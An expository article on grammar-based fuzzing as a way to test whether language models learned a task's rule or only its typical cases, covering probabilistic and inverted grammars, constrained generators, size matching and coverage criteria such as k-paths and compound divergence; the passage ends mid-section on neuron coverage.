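# Grammar-based fuzzing as a test of whether language models learned rules or only typical cases

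## The question and the method in outline

Grammar-based fuzzing is a method of testing software. A generator program produces test inputs from a grammar, which is a formal description of valid inputs, and a tester runs the software on them and looks for failures. The generator can pick anything the grammar allows, so many of its inputs are valid but unlike what people normally write. Engineers have used the method since around 1970, mostly on compilers and later on web browsers. Researchers now also apply it to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from very large collections of human text.

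Grammar-based fuzzing can be used to test whether a language model that does well on a task has learned the rule or only how to handle the cases that are common in its training data. The tasks in question have an exact answer for every input, such as evaluating an arithmetic expression or predicting the final values of a program's variables.

### Why a high score leaves the question open

Here, the rule of a task is the function that determines the correct answer for every valid input. A model has rule competence if it has a procedure that gives those answers for all valid inputs, up to a stated limit of length and effort. A heuristic is a shortcut that gives the right answer on common inputs by relying on a regularity that the rule doesn't guarantee.

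An ordinary test score can't show whether a model learned the rule or only the typical cases. If r(x) is the correct answer to input x, h(x) is the model's answer, and test inputs are drawn from a distribution P, then the model's expected error rate is P(h(x) ≠ r(x)), the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. There may be infinitely many such inputs, but if their combined probability is small, the error rate is still close to zero. A larger sample from P only measures that small number more precisely, so the tester has to draw inputs from a different distribution.

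### A small grammar

A grammar is a finite set of productions, and each production states how one symbol may expand into others. This one describes sums and products of single digits, with brackets and plus or minus signs in front:

```
expr    ::=  term    |  term "+" expr
term    ::=  factor  |  factor "*" term
factor  ::=  digit   |  "(" expr ")"  |  "-" factor  |  "+" factor
digit   ::=  "0" | "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
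```

The vertical bar separates alternatives, so the four lines hold eighteen productions (two, two, four and ten). Generation starts from `expr` and replaces one symbol at a time until only the characters in quotation marks remain. The valid strings are exactly the strings this process can produce. The grammar is a simplified version of one in *Fuzzing with Grammars*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book. It leaves out division, so every expression has a value, and subtraction, so a minus sign always means negation.

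Take `2 * --3`, whose value is 6. Its derivation tree records which productions yield it:

```
expr
└─ term
   ├─ factor ─ digit ─ 2
   ├─ *
   └─ term
      └─ factor
         ├─ -
         └─ factor
            ├─ -
            └─ factor ─ digit ─ 3
```

A grammar defines which strings are valid but not how often each should appear. A probabilistic grammar assigns a probability to every production, and the probabilities of the alternatives for any one symbol add up to 1. The probability of a derivation tree is the product of the probabilities of its productions, counting repeats. Suppose the two alternatives for `expr` are equally likely, as are the two for `term`. Suppose also that `factor` becomes a digit with probability 0.5, a negation with 0.3, and a bracket or a plus sign with 0.1 each, and that all ten digits are equally likely. The tree above then has a probability of about 0.000028,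 or one in 36,000 draws.

The weights also determine whether generation stops. If all four alternatives for `factor` had the same probability, each factor would lead to 1.5 further factors on average, mainly because a bracket opens a new expression, and some expansions would grow forever. With the weights above, the average is 0.8, and the typical expression is finite, with a mean of ten digits. The Fuzzing Book's simplest generator chooses uniformly and prevents endless growth by capping the number of symbols still waiting for expansion. One of its outputs, from the fuller grammar with subtraction and decimals, is `6 + -(++(2 * +----1.7)) - (9)`.

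A tester can set the weights by hand or estimate them from examples. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) describes FDLoop, a tool that learns a probabilistic grammar from sample inputs, then uses feedback from each round of tests to adjust the grammar towards the developer's goal. Weights estimated from human-written samples mostly produce typical inputs, but a tester can invert them to favour rare ones.

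A grammar of this sort can describe arithmetic expressions, but Zeller (2024) points out in *Advances in Language-Based Testing* that it can't express a condition such as "declare every variable before using it". Generators for programming languages therefore need extra constraints on top of the grammar.

### A model that ignores doubled minus signs

Suppose a model evaluates every expression in this small language correctly, except that it treats a run of minus signs as one minus.

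| Expression | Correct value | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| `3 + 4 * 2` | 11 | 11 |
| `2 * -3 + 7` | 1 | 1 |
| `-(-5)` | 5 | 5 |
| `---4` | −4 | −4 |
| `2 * --3` | 6 | −6 |
| `+-+--7` | −7 | 7 |

The heuristic works for runs of odd length, since three negations amount to one, and for `-(-5)`, because the bracket breaks up the run. It can fail only on runs of even length, which people hardly ever write. If two in every thousand expressions from school exercises contain such a run, the model scores at least 99.8% on those exercises.

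With the weights given earlier, about 40% of the generated expressions contain a run of even length. The model gets most of those wrong, though a few come out right by luck because the sign makes no difference, as in `0 * --3`. Both tests use the same model and task, and differ only in how often each kind of input appears.

Even in this toy case, some failures may reflect a performance limit rather than a missing rule, because generated expressions tend to be long and a model that has the rule can still slip in a long calculation. A failure on `2 * --3` is better evidence of a missing rule than a failure on an expression of fifty symbols, because `2 * --3` is short enough to rule out that explanation. A pass doesn't prove that the model has the rule. If the flaw appeared only in runs of exactly ten minus signs, most test sets of a thousand expressions drawn with these weights would miss it.

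### From compilers to language models

Linguists were generating random sentences from grammars before software testers adopted the technique. Yngve (1961) described a program that produced sentences by randomly choosing among the possible expansions of each symbol. Burkhardt (1967), in *Generating test programs from syntax*, brought automatic generation to software testing. In *Automatic Generation of Test Cases*, Hanford (1970) described a system that took a formal definition of a programming language's syntax and generated test programs for products that had to accept that language. Hanford had definitions for Algol, FORTRAN IV and a large part of PL/I. He reported that writing a definition was exacting work but also exposed obscurities in the language's existing documentation. Purdom (1972), in *A sentence generator for testing parsers*, presented a fast algorithm that finds a small set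 of short sentences which together use every production at least once.

The word "fuzz" came later, from a much cruder method. During a storm, line noise on a dial-up connection kept inserting stray characters into a researcher's commands, which crashed programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then fed streams of random characters to 88 standard programs on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. On each version, roughly a quarter to a third of the programs tested crashed or hung. Miller and his co-authors had reasoned beforehand that these programs should be thoroughly tested because they were in daily use. A program failed only if it crashed or hung. It didn't have to respond sensibly to pass, according to the project's page at UW-Madison, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*.

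Random characters almost never form a valid program, so on a compiler or interpreter this method mostly tests the code that rejects bad input. *Fuzzing with Code Fragments* (Holler, Herzig and Zeller, 2012) describes two conflicting requirements for an input, which has to be common enough to pass the interpreter's checks but uncommon enough to trigger exceptional behaviour. Their tool, LangFuzz, used a grammar to generate valid programs and took some of the code from programs that had caused failures before. It found 105 new severe vulnerabilities in Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter within three months. According to The Fuzzing Book, LangFuzz's total later passed 2,600 browser bugs, and Csmith, a similar generator for C, found more than 400 previously unknown compiler bugs.

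This record supports the basic premise because it shows that heavily used software can be right on ordinary inputs and wrong on valid, unusual ones. One failing expression doesn't show that a language model learned only typical cases, just as one Csmith bug doesn't show that a compiler merely imitates typical C programs. The evidence has to come from the pattern of failures, in particular whether they become more common as expressions become less familiar, after controlling for other sources of difficulty.

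Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, presented OGMA, to their knowledge the first systematic framework for testing machine-learning systems on inputs from a grammar. OGMA generated simple English sentences and gave each one to two commercial text classifiers, which assign topics such as sports or hobbies. If the two sets of topics barely overlapped, OGMA counted the sentence as an error for at least one classifier. It then changed one word at a time, turning "Mary saw my dog" into "Mary saw my cat", to look for more errors nearby. In the best case, 90% of the generated sentences produced such a disagreement. This result bears only loosely on rule learning, because no exact rule determines the topic of "Mary saw my dog", and the two classifiers might draw the boundaries between topics differently.

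Program execution has an exact rule, and the closest existing test of language models uses it. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked eleven language models to work out what programs in a small C-like language do, given a formal definition of that language. People wrote some of the programs, others were machine translations of human-written programs, and 165 came from a grammar-based fuzzer in the strict sense. Accuracy on final variable values reached 90% under the ordinary definition, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed the meanings of familiar operators and made the programs more complex.

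The generated programs are both stranger and much longer than the human-written ones, which weakens the comparison. The median human-written program has 19 lines, and the median generated one has 794. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), which reuses these programs, reports that the shortest generated program is longer than the longest human-written one. A lower score on the generated programs could therefore come from their strangeness, their length, or both.

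### Two other things people call fuzzing

In much of the literature that mentions both fuzzing and language models, the model is a tool for testing other software. *Learn&Fuzz* (2017), an early example with a neural network, trained the network on about 63,000 fragments of PDF files and used it to produce new fragments for testing the PDF reader in Microsoft's Edge browser. A run of nearly five days found one bug in the reader. Newer tools use the model in more ways. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) lists systems in which a language model writes test programs for deep-learning libraries, helps to construct a grammar for a network protocol, or writes the test generator itself. A failure in any of these tests is evidence about the software being tested and does not show whether the model has learned a rule.

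Both lines of work share a concern about using language models to generate tests. Zeller doubts that the models can find many bugs, since bugs call for valid but uncommon inputs and a model by construction supplies common ones. "By construction" seems too strong, because the algorithm in *Learn&Fuzz* gets uncommon inputs from such a model by deliberately inserting the least likely character where the network is most confident. Still, the tendency Zeller describes is real enough that a tester who asks one language model to invent hard cases for another may get mostly familiar ones.

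Security researchers also use "fuzzing" to mean altering prompts repeatedly until a model produces something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The model is the target in this case, but the attacker usually has no grammar and tests whether the output is harmful rather than whether it correctly answers a well-defined task.

### The parts of a test

A grammar-based test of rule learning has four parts. The generator samples inputs from the grammar with probabilities the tester controls. The coverage criterion lists what the test set should exercise, such as every production, so the tester can see what is missing. The oracle checks whether an output is correct, and for the arithmetic grammar a calculator is enough. Shrinking automatically simplifies a failing input for as long as it still fails. For the model with the doubled-minus flaw, it might reduce a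 forty-symbol expression to `--1`.

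## How to generate inputs that are valid but unusual

A generator that picks productions at random produces some strange inputs, but the tester has little control over how they are strange. *Inputs from Hell* (Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues, 2018) gains some control by measuring how often each production occurs in a sample of ordinary inputs and then inverting those frequencies.

### Counting productions and inverting the counts

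Their worked example starts from a single ordinary input, `1*(2+3)`, and an arithmetic grammar a little larger than the one above, with subtraction, division and numbers of more than one digit. A parser turns the input into its derivation tree, and the method counts how many times each symbol expands into each of its alternatives. If a symbol has n alternatives and the sample uses them c_1 to c_n times, the learned probability of alternative i is its share of the total:

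```
p_i = c_i / (c_1 + ... + c_n)
```

Generating with these probabilities gives more inputs of the same kind, such as `3 * 1 * 3` and `((2)) + 3`. To get inputs of a different kind, the method replaces each count with its reciprocal and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

```
q_i = (1/c_i) / (1/c_1 + ... + 1/c_n)
```

Counts of 8 and 2 become weights of 1/8 and 1/2, which rescale to 20% and 80%. A count of zero would give an infinite weight, so the unseen alternatives share all the probability equally and the seen ones get none. For `1*(2+3)` the result is:

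| Symbol and alternative | Count | Learned | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression: a single term | 2 | 66.7% | 0% |
| Expression: a sum | 1 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Expression: a difference | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Term: a single factor | 3 | 75% | 0% |
| Term: a product | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Term: a quotient | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Factor: a number | 3 | 75% | 0% |
| Factor: a bracket | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Factor: a plus sign, then a factor | 0 | 0% | 50% |
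| Factor: a minus sign, then a factor | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Number: one digit | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Number: several digits | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Digit: 1, 2 or 3 | 1 each | 33.3% each | 0% |
| Digit: any of the other seven | 0 each | 0% | 14.3% each |

The inverted probabilities change abruptly when a count drops from one to zero. Counts of 8, 2 and 1 invert to about 8%, 31% and 62%, while counts of 8, 2 and 0 invert to 0%, 0% and 100%. A production that occurred once in a million expansions would disappear from the inverted grammar if one of its alternatives never occurred. Adding one to every count before inverting fixes this, and turns 8, 2 and 0 into about 8%, 23% and 69%.

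With the inverted weights in the table, an expression also never ends, because it always expands into another expression minus a term. So the generator counts expansions, and once the count passes a set threshold, it ignores the weights and closes each open symbol in the fewest steps. In one published result, `-4 / +7 / 5 - 4 / 7 / 4 - 6 / 0 - 5 - 0`, all the numbers come from this closing phase, because the inverted weights never turn a factor into a number. Soremekun, Pavese and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version of *Inputs from Hell* that the closing phase biases the output away from the intended distribution, with effects that are hard to determine.

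### What inverted inputs reach in ordinary software

In the journal version, the researchers tested the technique on 20 Java programs that read JSON (a data format), JavaScript or CSS (the language of web page styling). For each format, they learned probabilities from five files picked at random from GitHub, then generated 100,000 inputs that imitated the files and 100,000 from the inverted grammar. The imitations ran 96% of the methods, or named blocks of code, that the five files had run, and the inverted inputs ran 82%. For short sequences of method calls, the figures were 94% and 61%. In a statistical test of the overall pattern of calls, the inverted inputs differed significantly from the sample files in 18 of 19 programs, but the imitations also differed in 14, so the test does little to separate the two kinds.

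Inverted inputs caused some failures that the imitations didn't. For example, the JavaScript line `var { a: {} = 'b' } = {};`, which is valid but uses a rare form of assignment, crashed Mozilla's Rhino engine. But averaged over the 20 programs, about 3% of inverted inputs caused a crash, against 6% of imitations. Each kind triggered nine different exceptions (error conditions that stop a program), with only four in common. A language model, too, may fail on typical inputs as well as unusual ones.

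### Rare combinations of common parts

Inversion makes rare productions common, but it can't single out a rare combination of common productions. For example, `-2 * -3` and `2 * --3` both equal 6, and in the small grammar above they use exactly the same productions the same number of times. Any assignment of probabilities to those productions therefore gives the two expressions the same probability. This means inversion can't favor `2 * --3`, the sort of expression that exposes the doubled-minus flaw, over `-2 * -3`, which is ordinary school arithmetic.

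Inversion can even make the generator less likely to produce inputs that expose such a flaw. Suppose that in a sample of school exercises, every 100 expansions of `factor` include 80 digits, 15 negations, 4 brackets and 1 plus sign. Inverting these weights gives about 1%, 5%, 19% and 75%. Because negation becomes rarer, the share of factors that expand into two minus signs in a row falls from about one in 44 with the learned weights to about one in 400. Even the learned weights produce far more doubled minuses than people write, because the generator chooses the second sign independently of the first.

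*ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) models how the probability of one grammar choice depends on others. Its main example is from SQL, a database query language, where a HAVING clause is more likely if the query also has a GROUP BY clause, although the paper's grammar allows either without the other. ExplainFuzz converts the grammar into a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes the probability of a whole input and can weight the same production differently at different positions. Across seven domains, it reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by a factor of 1.27 compared with an ordinary probabilistic grammar. The tester has to set a maximum input length in advance.

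Baiget and her colleagues mostly use the circuit to make inputs more realistic. A test of rule learning instead needs valid but unusual inputs, such as queries with HAVING and no GROUP BY. The same circuit could help find them, since it can compute which permitted combinations are improbable.

### Inputs that have no correct answer

Four of the eight inverted expressions that Pavese and his colleagues print contain a division by zero, such as `6 / 0`, so they are grammatical but have no value. Such inputs can be useful in ordinary software testing, where a crash on division by zero is a bug. But a language model has no correct number to give for `6 / 0`, so the tester has to discard the input unless the task specifies how to report an error.

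Discarding invalid inputs after generation is easy, but it biases the sample toward short expressions. If one divisor in ten is zero, 90% of expressions with one division survive, but only 35% of those with ten. Discarding also becomes impractical for programming languages, where most random strings from the grammar break some rule that the grammar doesn't capture.

Another option is to write a generator that avoids invalid inputs from the start. The fuzzer that Thimmaiah and colleagues used for their C-like language first picks a number of variables and declares them all. It then builds arithmetic expressions from those variables and the constants 0 to 9. It also adds a new variable to each loop so that the loop will probably end. This approach works well, but someone has to write a new generator for each language.

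A more general method keeps the grammar and adds constraints on its derivation trees. ISLa was the first generator of this type. Its constraint language is essentially first-order logic over derivation trees, according to *FLAT* (2025), so a tester can require, for example, that every variable be declared before it is used. *Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"* (Steinhöfel, 2022) gives length conditions as another example of what an ISLa constraint can express and a grammar of this sort can't.

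Writing a constraint is much easier than finding inputs that satisfy it. ISLa relies on a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, and solvers are slow on text. Its successor, FANDANGO, takes constraints written in Python and uses an evolutionary search, which generates inputs and keeps mutating them until they meet the constraints. A Python constraint could evaluate every divisor and require a non-zero result, which would also rule out `6 / (3 - 3)`. *Search-Based Generation of Complex Inputs with FANDANGO* (2026) reports that this search is up to a thousand times as fast as the solver-based approach and that every input it generated was valid.

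Valid inputs can still be trivial. In *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs*, Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025) used FANDANGO to generate data tables in which every row had to have the same number of fields. It produced only tables with one row or one column, which satisfy the constraint trivially. When they required exactly three rows and three columns, it took more than ten seconds to produce one table. Their version, FANDANGO-RS, compiles the grammar into fast code and treats the constraints as separate goals in the search. It generated 877 valid programs a minute in a subset of C, where FANDANGO generated none.

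### Steering the generator by its results

The methods so far fix the weights before the test begins, whereas FDLoop, the tool described in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, changes them as results come in. In each round it generates a batch of inputs, changes single characters in some of them, runs the software on the batch, and keeps the input that best serves the tester's goal. It then relearns the weights from that input, alters them slightly at random, and starts again.

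Kirschner and Soremekun, who built FDLoop, illustrate it with a faulty function that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and crashes when the second is zero. None of the eight sample inputs had zero as the second number. Changing one character turned `euclid(21,4)` into `euclid(21,0)`, which crashed, and later rounds concentrated on inputs such as `euclid(39,0)`. Inverting the sample's probabilities also exposed the bug, but it produced mostly zeros, and its inputs ran only 36% of the function's code, compared with 82% for the original samples. On 20 real programs, FDLoop beat all five rival methods in 86% of settings and was up to twice as good as the best of them at causing errors.

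OGMA makes smaller changes, replacing one word of a sentence at a time, which is a single leaf of the derivation tree. If the new sentence no longer makes the two text classifiers disagree, OGMA returns to the previous sentence and tries a different leaf. In the best case Udeshi and Chattopadhyay reported, the disagreement rate was 90%, compared with 71% for random sentences from the same grammars. Without backtracking, it was 58%, worse than random. Their reported improvement of up to 489% comes from the strictest definition of disagreement, under which OGMA found 41 cases in 172 sentences and random generation found 8 in 198. Under the looser definitions, the two methods performed about equally.

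A directed search finds many failures, but its failure rate is hard to interpret. OGMA searches near sentences that have already failed, which partly explains its 90% failure rate. To measure how often a model fails on atypical inputs, a tester needs a sample chosen without regard to the model's answers. Directed search can then find more failures to study. If it starts only from atypical inputs, it will find most failures there, so a fair comparison has to search equally from typical inputs.

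### Unusual compared with what

An input is unusual only relative to a reference sample, which for most language models stands in for training data the tester can't see. In the worked example, 7 counts as unusual because the sample, one short expression, didn't contain it. But 7 should be no harder than 3 for a model that can do arithmetic. Three digits are also far too few to show that 7 is rare. If digits occurred independently, a digit that made up 63% of all digits would still have a 5% chance of not appearing among three. In a sample of 3,000 digits, a digit with the same 5% chance of being absent would make up only 0.1% of all digits.

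The five GitHub files per format are a small sample too. Soremekun and colleagues repeated their experiment with different files, using between one and fifty of them, and found the same contrast between imitations and inverted inputs. This supports the method, but it doesn't tell a tester what a particular language model was trained on. Testers can rarely ask someone who knows, but Udeshi and Chattopadhyay did so in their work on OGMA. They sent failing sentences, such as "the monkey shot Bob", to the classifiers' developers, who confirmed that the main cause was inadequate training on text of that type. Researchers who train their own models can avoid the guesswork by using two generators that cover the same problem space with different frequencies.

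For a pretrained model, the obvious alternative is to use the probability that the model itself assigns to the input. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) gives the standard calculation for a piece of code c with tokens t_1 to t_n:

```
p(c) = p(t_1) × p(t_2 | t_1) × ... × p(t_n | t_1 ... t_(n-1))
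```

The perplexity of a text c with n tokens is the nth root of 1/p(c), so it averages over the tokens, and a higher value means less predictable text. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes in ten projects and found that language models assigned significantly lower probability to the buggy code.

However, a language model and a grammar can assign very different probabilities to the same program. In *On the Naturalness of Fuzzer Generated Code*, Kambhamettu, Billos and colleagues (2022) used a language model trained on human-written code to score programs from Csmith, the C generator that exposed hundreds of compiler bugs. The generated programs were more predictable per token than human-written C, and those that triggered compiler bugs tended to be more predictable still. They were unpredictable only when judged by Csmith's own probabilities. One plausible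 reason is that generated code repeats the same few constructions, so a model can soon guess the next token from the preceding ones, even when the program as a whole is odd.

A test set produced by a fuzzer is not necessarily atypical. Perplexity is an imperfect check because it measures how familiar the text is, and the underlying calculation may be more or less familiar than the text. Renaming a variable from `total` to `qzx7`, for example, makes a program less predictable without changing what it computes. It is sensible to define the atypical group by frequency in a large sample of human writing and then check its perplexity under the tested model. If those inputs are as predictable to the model as ordinary ones, a high score on them is weak evidence that it has learned the rule.

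### Controlling for size

Unusual inputs often also differ from ordinary ones in size, and larger problems are harder even for a model that has learned the rule. Inverting the weights is partly responsible, because the productions that end an expansion, such as a factor becoming a digit, are usually the most common in human writing, and inversion makes them less likely. With the school-exercise weights above, and even odds for the alternatives of `expr` and `term`, each factor leads to 0.32 further factors on average, and the mean expression has about five digits. After inversion, each factor leads to about 1.6 further factors, and some expressions would grow without end if the cap did not limit their size.

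Keeping only inputs that contain a rare production also favors long inputs. If each expansion has a 1% chance of using that production, an input with ten expansions contains it about 10% of the time, and an input with a hundred contains it about 63% of the time.

Ranking inputs by total probability is even worse, because each extra expansion multiplies the total by another number below 1. With the school-exercise weights and equally common digits, `1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1` is about 700 million times less probable than `2 * --3`, even though `2 * --3` looks stranger. Taking the geometric mean of the expansion probabilities corrects this, giving 0.38 for the sum of ones and 0.30 for `2 * --3`.

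The size difference isn't always in the expected direction. In the experiments by Soremekun and colleagues, inverted JavaScript inputs averaged 11,061 nodes in their derivation trees, against 400 for imitations, while inverted JSON inputs averaged 68, against 3,058. Inverted inputs were not deeper on average in any of the three formats. Bettscheider's *Input Grammars in Practice* (2025) found that the usual way of measuring how accurately a tool has inferred a program's grammar is biased towards short inputs. Testers therefore have to measure input sizes, because the choice of method doesn't determine them. The size difference can be very large, as in the programs generated by Thimmaiah and colleagues.

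Size also has several aspects to check separately. Length matters because a model has to keep track of the whole input. The tester should count it in the model's own tokens, since some models read `--` as a single token. Depth matters because some nested parts can't be processed until others are finished. Inputs of the same length and depth can also require very different numbers of computation steps. When Kirschner and Soremekun set FDLoop to maximise running time on the greatest-common-divisor function, it produced pairs such as 121393 and 75025. These are neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, the worst case for the standard algorithm, which needs 24 divisions for them but four for 120000 and 75000.

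To match typical and atypical inputs, the tester generates far more than needed, measures each on length, depth and steps, and sorts them into bins with equal or nearly equal values. The tester then keeps equal numbers of typical and atypical inputs from each bin and discards the rest. If the two groups hardly overlap in size, few inputs survive, and statistical adjustment can't make up for the missing comparisons. The tester then has to make the generator produce inputs of particular sizes. Constraints like the three rows and three columns that Crump and colleagues imposed on FANDANGO can do this, provided the search still finds varied solutions.

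Matched pairs give tighter control. Replacing a leaf, as OGMA does, changes the content of the derivation tree but keeps its shape. Moving a production can keep the same parts but combine them differently. For example, `2 * --3` and `-2 * -3` have the same number of characters, the same three operations and the same answer, and their trees differ by only one level of depth. If, over many pairs, a model reliably gets expressions like the second right and expressions like the first wrong, neither length nor the amount of arithmetic can explain the difference.

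## Measuring how much of the rule a test set covers

Matching typical and atypical inputs on size makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't guarantee that the inputs cover much of the task. For example, a thousand well-matched expressions could all lack brackets. To guard against this, a coverage criterion lists what a test set should include, and the test set's coverage is the share of that list it contains.

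### Counting productions and paths

Purdom's algorithm from 1972 aims at production coverage, which is complete when every production occurs in at least one derivation tree. For the small arithmetic grammar this takes very little. Between them, these two expressions use all eighteen productions:

```
-(0 + 1) * +2
3 + 4 * 5 + 6 * 7 + 8 * 9
```

Their values are −2 and 137. The model that treats a run of minus signs as one minus gets both right, because neither expression has two minus signs in a row. So a test set can reach 100% production coverage and still miss the one combination the model gets wrong.

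The same thing happens in real software. Hennessy and Power (2005), in *An Analysis of Rule Coverage as a Criterion*, cut a suite of more than 5,000 C++ test programs to 26 that still used every production of the C++ grammar. They then planted faults in three tools that read C++ code. Depending on the tool, the reduced suite missed 59%, 96% or all of the faults that the full suite caught. Hennessy and Power didn't try 26 programs chosen at random, so some of the loss may come from running so few tests.

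*Systematically Covering Input Structure* (Havrikov and Zeller, 2019) proposed a criterion that also accounts for context. A k-path is a chain of k symbols in a derivation tree, each produced by expanding the one above it. Each place a symbol occurs in the grammar counts separately, so the `factor` after a minus sign is a different item from the `factor` at the start of a product. With k = 1, the items to cover are single symbols, and with k = 2, they are all the pairs of a symbol and one it can directly expand into.

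The k-path coverage of a test set is the number of different k-paths in its derivation trees divided by the number the grammar allows. Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller, in *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage*, work this out for a grammar of simplified JavaScript expressions. The input `x+42` contains 12 of that grammar's 125 2-paths, or 9.6%. The same way of counting gives these totals:

| k | Small arithmetic grammar | JavaScript expression grammar |
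|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 39 |
| 2 | 66 | 125 |
| 3 | 216 | 523 |
| 4 | 684 | 2,331 |
| 5 | 2,092 | 10,245 |

From k = 2, each increase of k by one roughly triples the number of paths for the small grammar and more than quadruples it for the larger one. The number of tests grows more slowly because one derivation tree contains many paths. Havrikov and Zeller's generator builds a tree around one missing path, completes it, and marks every other path in the tree as covered. For JSON it needed 58 files at k = 3 and 201 at k = 5. For Markdown, whose grammar is much larger, it needed 11,409 at k = 5.

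A test set can cover every 2-path and 3-path and still miss the doubled-minus flaw. One of the 2-paths is a minus sign under the `factor` that follows another minus sign, so full 2-path coverage requires two minus signs in a row somewhere. But `---4` satisfies that requirement, and the flawed model gets `---4` right. Runs of one and three minus signs are enough to cover all the 3-paths as well. The first path that requires exactly two minus signs before a digit appears at k = 4, and even then the test could be `--0`, where the sign doesn't affect the answer. A flaw that appears only in runs of exactly ten minus signs would need k = 12, and the small grammar has about 4.5 million 12-paths.

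Even a small k helps when testing ordinary software. Havrikov and Zeller compared their generator with an existing one on 24 Java programs, using the same number of inputs from each. With k = 3, theirs ran more of the code's branches in 23 of the 24 programs. With k = 5, the two generators together triggered 23 different exceptions, eight found only by the k-path inputs and three only by the existing generator's. The advantage in branches shrank at k = 5, probably because a parser runs the same code for lists nested two deep and three deep. This smaller advantage is a poor reason to stop at k = 3 when testing a language model, because a model could handle two levels of brackets and fail at six.

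Programs that infer a grammar from examples are a closer comparison, since they learn from samples as language models do. Bettscheider examined grammars inferred by the tool Treevada. Its JSON grammar accepted lists and values but rejected any list that held exactly one value, such as `[null]`. Its grammar for a small C-like language accepted brackets around an `if` condition but rejected them elsewhere. Both faults show up in 2-paths but not in single symbols.

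### Combinations that no single path contains

A k-path only runs down the derivation tree, so it can't include symbols from two different branches. The two minus signs in `-2 * -3` are on different branches, so a model that mishandled products of two negative numbers could pass a test set with full k-path coverage for any k.

In combinatorial testing, the tester lists the factors that can vary, gives each a few possible values, and picks tests so that every combination of values for any t factors occurs at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) illustrate this with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. These allow eight configurations, but four tests cover every pair of values (t = 2).

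A recursive grammar has no fixed list of factors, so the tester must first choose a shape of expression, such as two numbers joined by an operator. If each number can have zero, one or two minus signs and the operator is plus or times, there are three factors, with 18 combinations and 21 pairs of values. Nine well-chosen expressions cover all the pairs, but they may miss a flaw that appears only in `--2 * --3`, because it depends on all three factors.

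The number of combinations grows quickly here too. A shape with ten factors and four values for each has 720 two-way combinations, 7,680 three-way and 860,160 six-way. Covering all the six-way combinations takes at least 4,096 tests, while covering every combination of all ten factors takes about a million.

The case for testing combinations of at most six factors comes from failure records. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that progressively fewer involve three or more. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, the agency's researchers have never found a failure that needed more than six. The records cover conventional programs, in which a programmer writes conditions such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is low". A neural network has no such short list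 of conditions, so there is little reason to assume that six factors are enough for a language model.

### New combinations of known parts

Production and path coverage describe only the test set, but whether a test shows rule learning also depends on which combinations appeared in the training data. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, measure this with two numbers, one for atoms and one for compounds. Atoms are the individual steps that generate an example, such as productions, and compounds are connected groups of those steps. If a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" contains only known atoms but a new compound.

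Both numbers compare the frequencies in the training set, p_1, p_2 and so on, with the frequencies of the same items in the test set, q_1, q_2 and so on:

```
C_a(P, Q)            =  sum over items k of  p_k^a × q_k^(1-a)
atom divergence      =  1 - C_0.5, computed on atoms
compound divergence  =  1 - C_0.1, computed on compounds
```

A divergence of 0 means the two sets have the same frequencies, and 1 means they have no items in common. The small exponent in the compound formula makes the divergence depend much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. Suppose half the compounds in a test set are single minuses and half are doubled ones. If doubled minuses make up 1% of the training compounds, the compound divergence is about 0.13. If they never occur in training, it is 0.46. With an exponent of 0.5, removing them from training would raise the divergence only from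 0.23 to 0.29.

Keysers and colleagues generated 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each with a matching database query, and trained three kinds of neural network to translate the questions into queries. They split the data into training and test sets in several ways, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 in the splits designed to vary compound divergence. On random splits, every network got more than 95% of the test questions right. On splits with the highest compound divergence, about 0.7, all three scored below 20%. The pattern was similar on SCAN, an older dataset of artificial commands.

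Length might explain part of that drop, since the high-divergence splits had somewhat shorter examples in training than in testing. But across all the splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and the ratio of lengths for only 11% to 22%. This is fairly good evidence that new combinations were the main difficulty for those networks. The networks were small by current standards and learned only from the generated questions, so we can infer little from this result about a large pretrained model.

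To apply the measure to a pretrained model, a tester again has to use a large sample of human writing in place of the training data. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method to datasets that weren't generated from a grammar, by swapping examples between the training and test sets until compound divergence is high and every atom still occurs in training. The pair from the previous section, `-2 * -3` and `2 * --3`, is a small example of the same idea, since the two expressions have zero atom divergence and differ only in their compounds.

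### Coverage inside the network

Software testers also measure coverage inside the program, usually as the share of its lines or branches that a test set runs. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run, and they can still miss one in a line they do run. In the faulty greatest-common-divisor function from *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, inputs chosen to maximise coverage ran 100% of the code and caused no exceptions. Inputs chosen to cause exceptions ran 18% of the code and caused four exceptions.

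Neuron coverage applies the idea to neural networks, whose units, called neurons, each output a number. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) traces the simplest version to a testing tool called DeepXplore. In this version, a neuron counts as covered if its output reaches a threshold t, which the tester chooses, at least once during the tests.

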